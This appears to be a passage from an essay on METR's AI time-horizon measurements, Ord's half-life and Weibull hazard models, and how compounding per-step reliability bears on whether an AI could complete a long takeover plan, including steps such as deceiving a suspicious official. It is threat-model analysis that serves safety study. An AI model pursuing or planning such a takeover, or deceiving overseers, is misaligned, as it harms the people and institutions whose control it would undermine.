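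METR wants long tasks to consist of steps that depend on each other, such as debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand unrelated one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. METR's data therefore resembles an execution chain more closely than separate tests of each step would. By the same measure, a takeover plan requiring a huge amount of labour could be fairly short if copies of the AI could do most of the work in parallel.

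### Ord's half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's early results looked like radioactive decay. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard for each minute of work, measured in human time. The 50% horizon, written T₅₀, is then the agent's half-life, and for a task of length t:

P(success) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

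If the product model uses minutes in place of steps, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Using minutes avoids having to decide how finely to divide a plan, because a 60-minute task has the same chance of success as all six of its 10-minute subtasks together.

The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate p, which is T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5):

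| Required success rate | Horizon as a share of T₅₀ | For an agent with a 12-hour T₅₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | about 1/69 | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/693 | 1 minute |

Ord's essay gives 1/70 for both of the last two rows. That is correct for 99%, but by the formula the 99.9% horizon is ten times shorter, about 1/700.

A constant hazard rate fitted the early data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord saw this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. This is the closest any result has come to supporting the sceptic's premises with data. But Ord called the evidence suggestive and hadn't yet tested the fit formally.

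The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, the share was a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. For the six newer AI models in the table, it ranges from about a quarter down to a tenth. These shares come from METR's fitted curves, so they are not independent tests, but all of them are below the predicted third.

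### Hazards that fall with length

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which engineers use for parts whose risk of failure changes with age. It adds an exponent, k:

P(success) = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's model. If k is above 1, the hazard rises over time, as it does for a part that wears out, and if k is below 1, the hazard falls, as it does for a machine that will probably last once it has survived its first weeks. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model. This convinced Ord, who withdrew his earlier hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that the estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with about 0.37 for humans.

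| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of T₅₀ | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 1/10 of T₅₀ | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| T₅₀ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × T₅₀ | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 10 × T₅₀ | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

All three curves pass through 50% at the same length, so an agent with a lower hazard late in the task must have a higher one early on. This weakens the case for scepticism about long plans when the tasks are long, but strengthens it when they are short. At ten times the 50% horizon, an agent whose hazard falls during the task succeeds about 6% of the time, about 65 times as often as one with a constant hazard. But its 99% horizon is only about 1/1,160 of T₅₀, compared with 1/69 for a constant hazard. If T₅₀ is 12 hours, that is 37 seconds instead of ten minutes.

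Ord had already noticed in 2025 that people's success rate falls unusually slowly as tasks get longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. A constant hazard would give 0.4% at 12 hours. (His essay gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate at each doubling of task length after the first, instead of squaring it.) A k of 0.37 gives 22% at 12 hours.

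People may be better at correcting their mistakes, but there are more ordinary explanations. The human results combine people of different ability, and the most able would account for most of the successes on long tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, also points out that some of the human testers lacked the right expertise or gave up out of boredom, and that METR's pay scheme encouraged them to quit early.

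AI models improved over the years because their hazard fell at every task length, while k hardly changed. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a more human k, because its 80% horizon was short for a model with such a long 50% horizon, but its estimated k was similar to that of other models. He was puzzled and suspected noise in the data.

### Settling in or a mix of tasks

METR's data records whether each run succeeded. Hamilton inferred the falling hazard by comparing short tasks with long ones, and nobody observed it fall during a run. The hazard may fall because an agent has less left to get wrong once it has understood the instructions and found an approach that works. Alternatively, each task may have a constant hazard that is higher for some tasks than for others, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote to his 2025 essay.

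Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. At a certain length, the agent succeeds at 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. Each task has a constant hazard, so doubling the length squares both rates, to 64% and 4%, which average 34%. At ten times the length, the average is about 5%. These averages are close to the 35% and 6% in the table for k = 0.6, even though the hazard never falls during any task. As in the earlier examples of averaging over cases, most of the remaining successes are on easy tasks. On short tasks, this mix gives a higher success rate than the Weibull curve, and matching the curve there would require adding a few very hard tasks.

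METR's results show that tasks of similar length differ a great deal in difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every task, all six attempts would succeed or all six would fail on only 3% of tasks. So the mix of easy and hard tasks must account for some of the apparent decline in hazard, and may account for all of it.

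The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AIs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AIs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A plateau in difficulty could also look like a falling hazard in a fitted curve.

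To separate these explanations, researchers would have to repeat the same tasks many times and record when each failed run went irreparably wrong. If each task has a constant hazard, runs still on track should fail at the same rate throughout. If agents become more reliable as they work, that rate should be highest near the start. Researchers could also start some runs halfway through, using correct work prepared by someone else. If those agents fail in the second half more often than agents that did the first half themselves, then either doing the first half helps or the agents that got through it had chosen a better approach.

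If agents settle in, an AI that gets through the early stages of any takeover plan has improving odds in the later ones. If the decline comes from mixing tasks, the AI's odds don't improve in this way, because a takeover is one task and probably a hard one. In the example with two kinds of task, the agent's 5% success rate at ten times the length comes almost entirely from the easy tasks. On the hard ones, it succeeds about once in 10 million attempts.

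Hazards seemed to rise with length in the puzzles that Guo and colleagues studied and in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues.

### Success rates far from 50%

The choice of curve has little effect on estimates near the 50% horizon, where there is plenty of data, but a large effect elsewhere. METR uses a log-logistic curve, in which the odds of success are proportional to a power of the task's length. Hamilton found that it fits about as well as the Weibull curve, and perhaps slightly better. Yet according to Ord, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the log-logistic curve. He slightly favours the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but his main conclusion is that nobody knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability.

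METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Faulty tasks could also distort the result, since no agent could reach 99% at any length if even 2% of the tasks were impossible. This gap matters for the product model because a plan with dozens of steps is likely to work only if p is around 99% or higher.

The curves differ even more for tasks much longer than the horizon. Suppose a takeover plan is a thousand times as long as an AI's 50% horizon. For the early Mythos Preview, that would be around nine years of full-time work by one person. A constant hazard gives a success rate of about 1 in 10³⁰¹, and the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives 1 in 10¹⁹. A log-logistic curve gives 1 in 1,000 if a task four times as long has a quarter of the odds of success, which is roughly what METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All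 of these numbers come from extending a curve far beyond the tasks anyone has tested, so a sceptic can't use METR's data to show that such a plan would be hopeless.

### How fewer errors make longer plans possible

Small error rates compound in the product model, but so do small improvements in reliability. At a per-step success rate of p, the number of steps an AI can complete half the time is:

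n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

For a different target, such as 90%, 0.9 replaces 0.5. With the 50% target and rare errors, n is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of plan the AI can manage.

| Per-step success rate (p) | Steps at 50% overall | Steps at 90% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

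An improvement in per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% would be hard to notice in a test of single steps, because the AI would succeed only nine more times in a thousand. But it raises the length of the longest plan the AI has an even chance of completing from about 69 steps to 693. A 200-step plan would succeed 13% of the time at 99% reliability and 82% of the time at 99.9%, so the argument that such a plan is out of reach would hold only at the lower reliability.

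Such an argument can therefore go out of date quickly. METR's first paper on time horizons found that they doubled every seven months. Metavert reports that METR's current fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days, with a confidence interval of 104 to 158. ErnestScribbler found that this pace is much more certain than the horizons themselves, as the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. In Ord's model, the hazard halves each time the horizon doubles. If the error rates in the running example halved every 129 days, the plan's chance of success would rise from 36% to 60%, then 78%, then 88% in just over a year. A 100-step plan that started at 95% reliability per step would go from a 0.6% chance of success to 53% in the same time.

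If hazards fall during a task, the chance of success rises somewhat more slowly as the horizon grows. With a k of 0.6, three doublings of the horizon raise a 36% chance of success to 74%, compared with 88% if hazards are constant. But in either case, the plan that was a thousand times too long needs only about ten doublings to reach a 50% chance. Ten doublings would take three and a half years at the current pace, or almost six at the older one.

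The trend may not continue that long, but people have underestimated it so far. In January 2026, when the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

### Whether the hardest steps improve as fast

The sceptic's best reply is that a falling average error rate doesn't help a plan much if the error rate at its hardest steps stays the same. In the version of the running example with 15 steps that are certain to succeed and five hard steps that each have a 70% chance, the whole plan has a 17% chance of success. If the error rate at the hard steps halves every four months, the plan's chance rises to 83% after a year. If it halves once a year, the chance rises to 44%. If it doesn't fall at all, the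 chance stays at 17%, however good the AI gets at everything else.

AI agents improve unevenly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, covers work that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning is harder to use when no program can check the answer.

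Success rates vary widely even within technical work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. The average of the two success rates would be a poor predictor of success for a plan that depends on the second kind of task.

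In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that METR-style forecasts badly overstate what AI can do in real work. He compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR horizons estimated from models' scores on a general index of ability. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts predicted.

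Part of this gap may come from requests that no AI could fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible, the agents could succeed at most 80% of the time, and their 80% horizon would be close to zero even if they completed every other request. An 80% horizon on unfiltered work therefore depends heavily on what people ask for. The comparison also uses converted index scores rather than METR's own measurements of those models.

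A shorter horizon in some kind of work would mainly delay the AI if that horizon grew as fast as the one for software. A skill with a horizon a hundred times shorter than software's would be less than seven doublings behind, or about two years and four months at METR's current rate. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, with horizons at different levels. The sceptic therefore has to argue that AI improves more slowly at the hard steps. Naam's finding about OpenAI is some evidence for that, although it covers only a few months at one company.

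Nobody has measured a trend for the steps that worry sceptics most, such as deceiving a suspicious official on the first attempt. The error rate at those steps depends on the opponents as well as the AI. People who expect a more capable AI may improve their defences, and use AI to do it, whereas a program doesn't become harder to debug because the agent debugging it has improved. If the defences improved as fast as the AI, its success rate at those steps might not rise, even while its time horizon on software tasks kept doubling.
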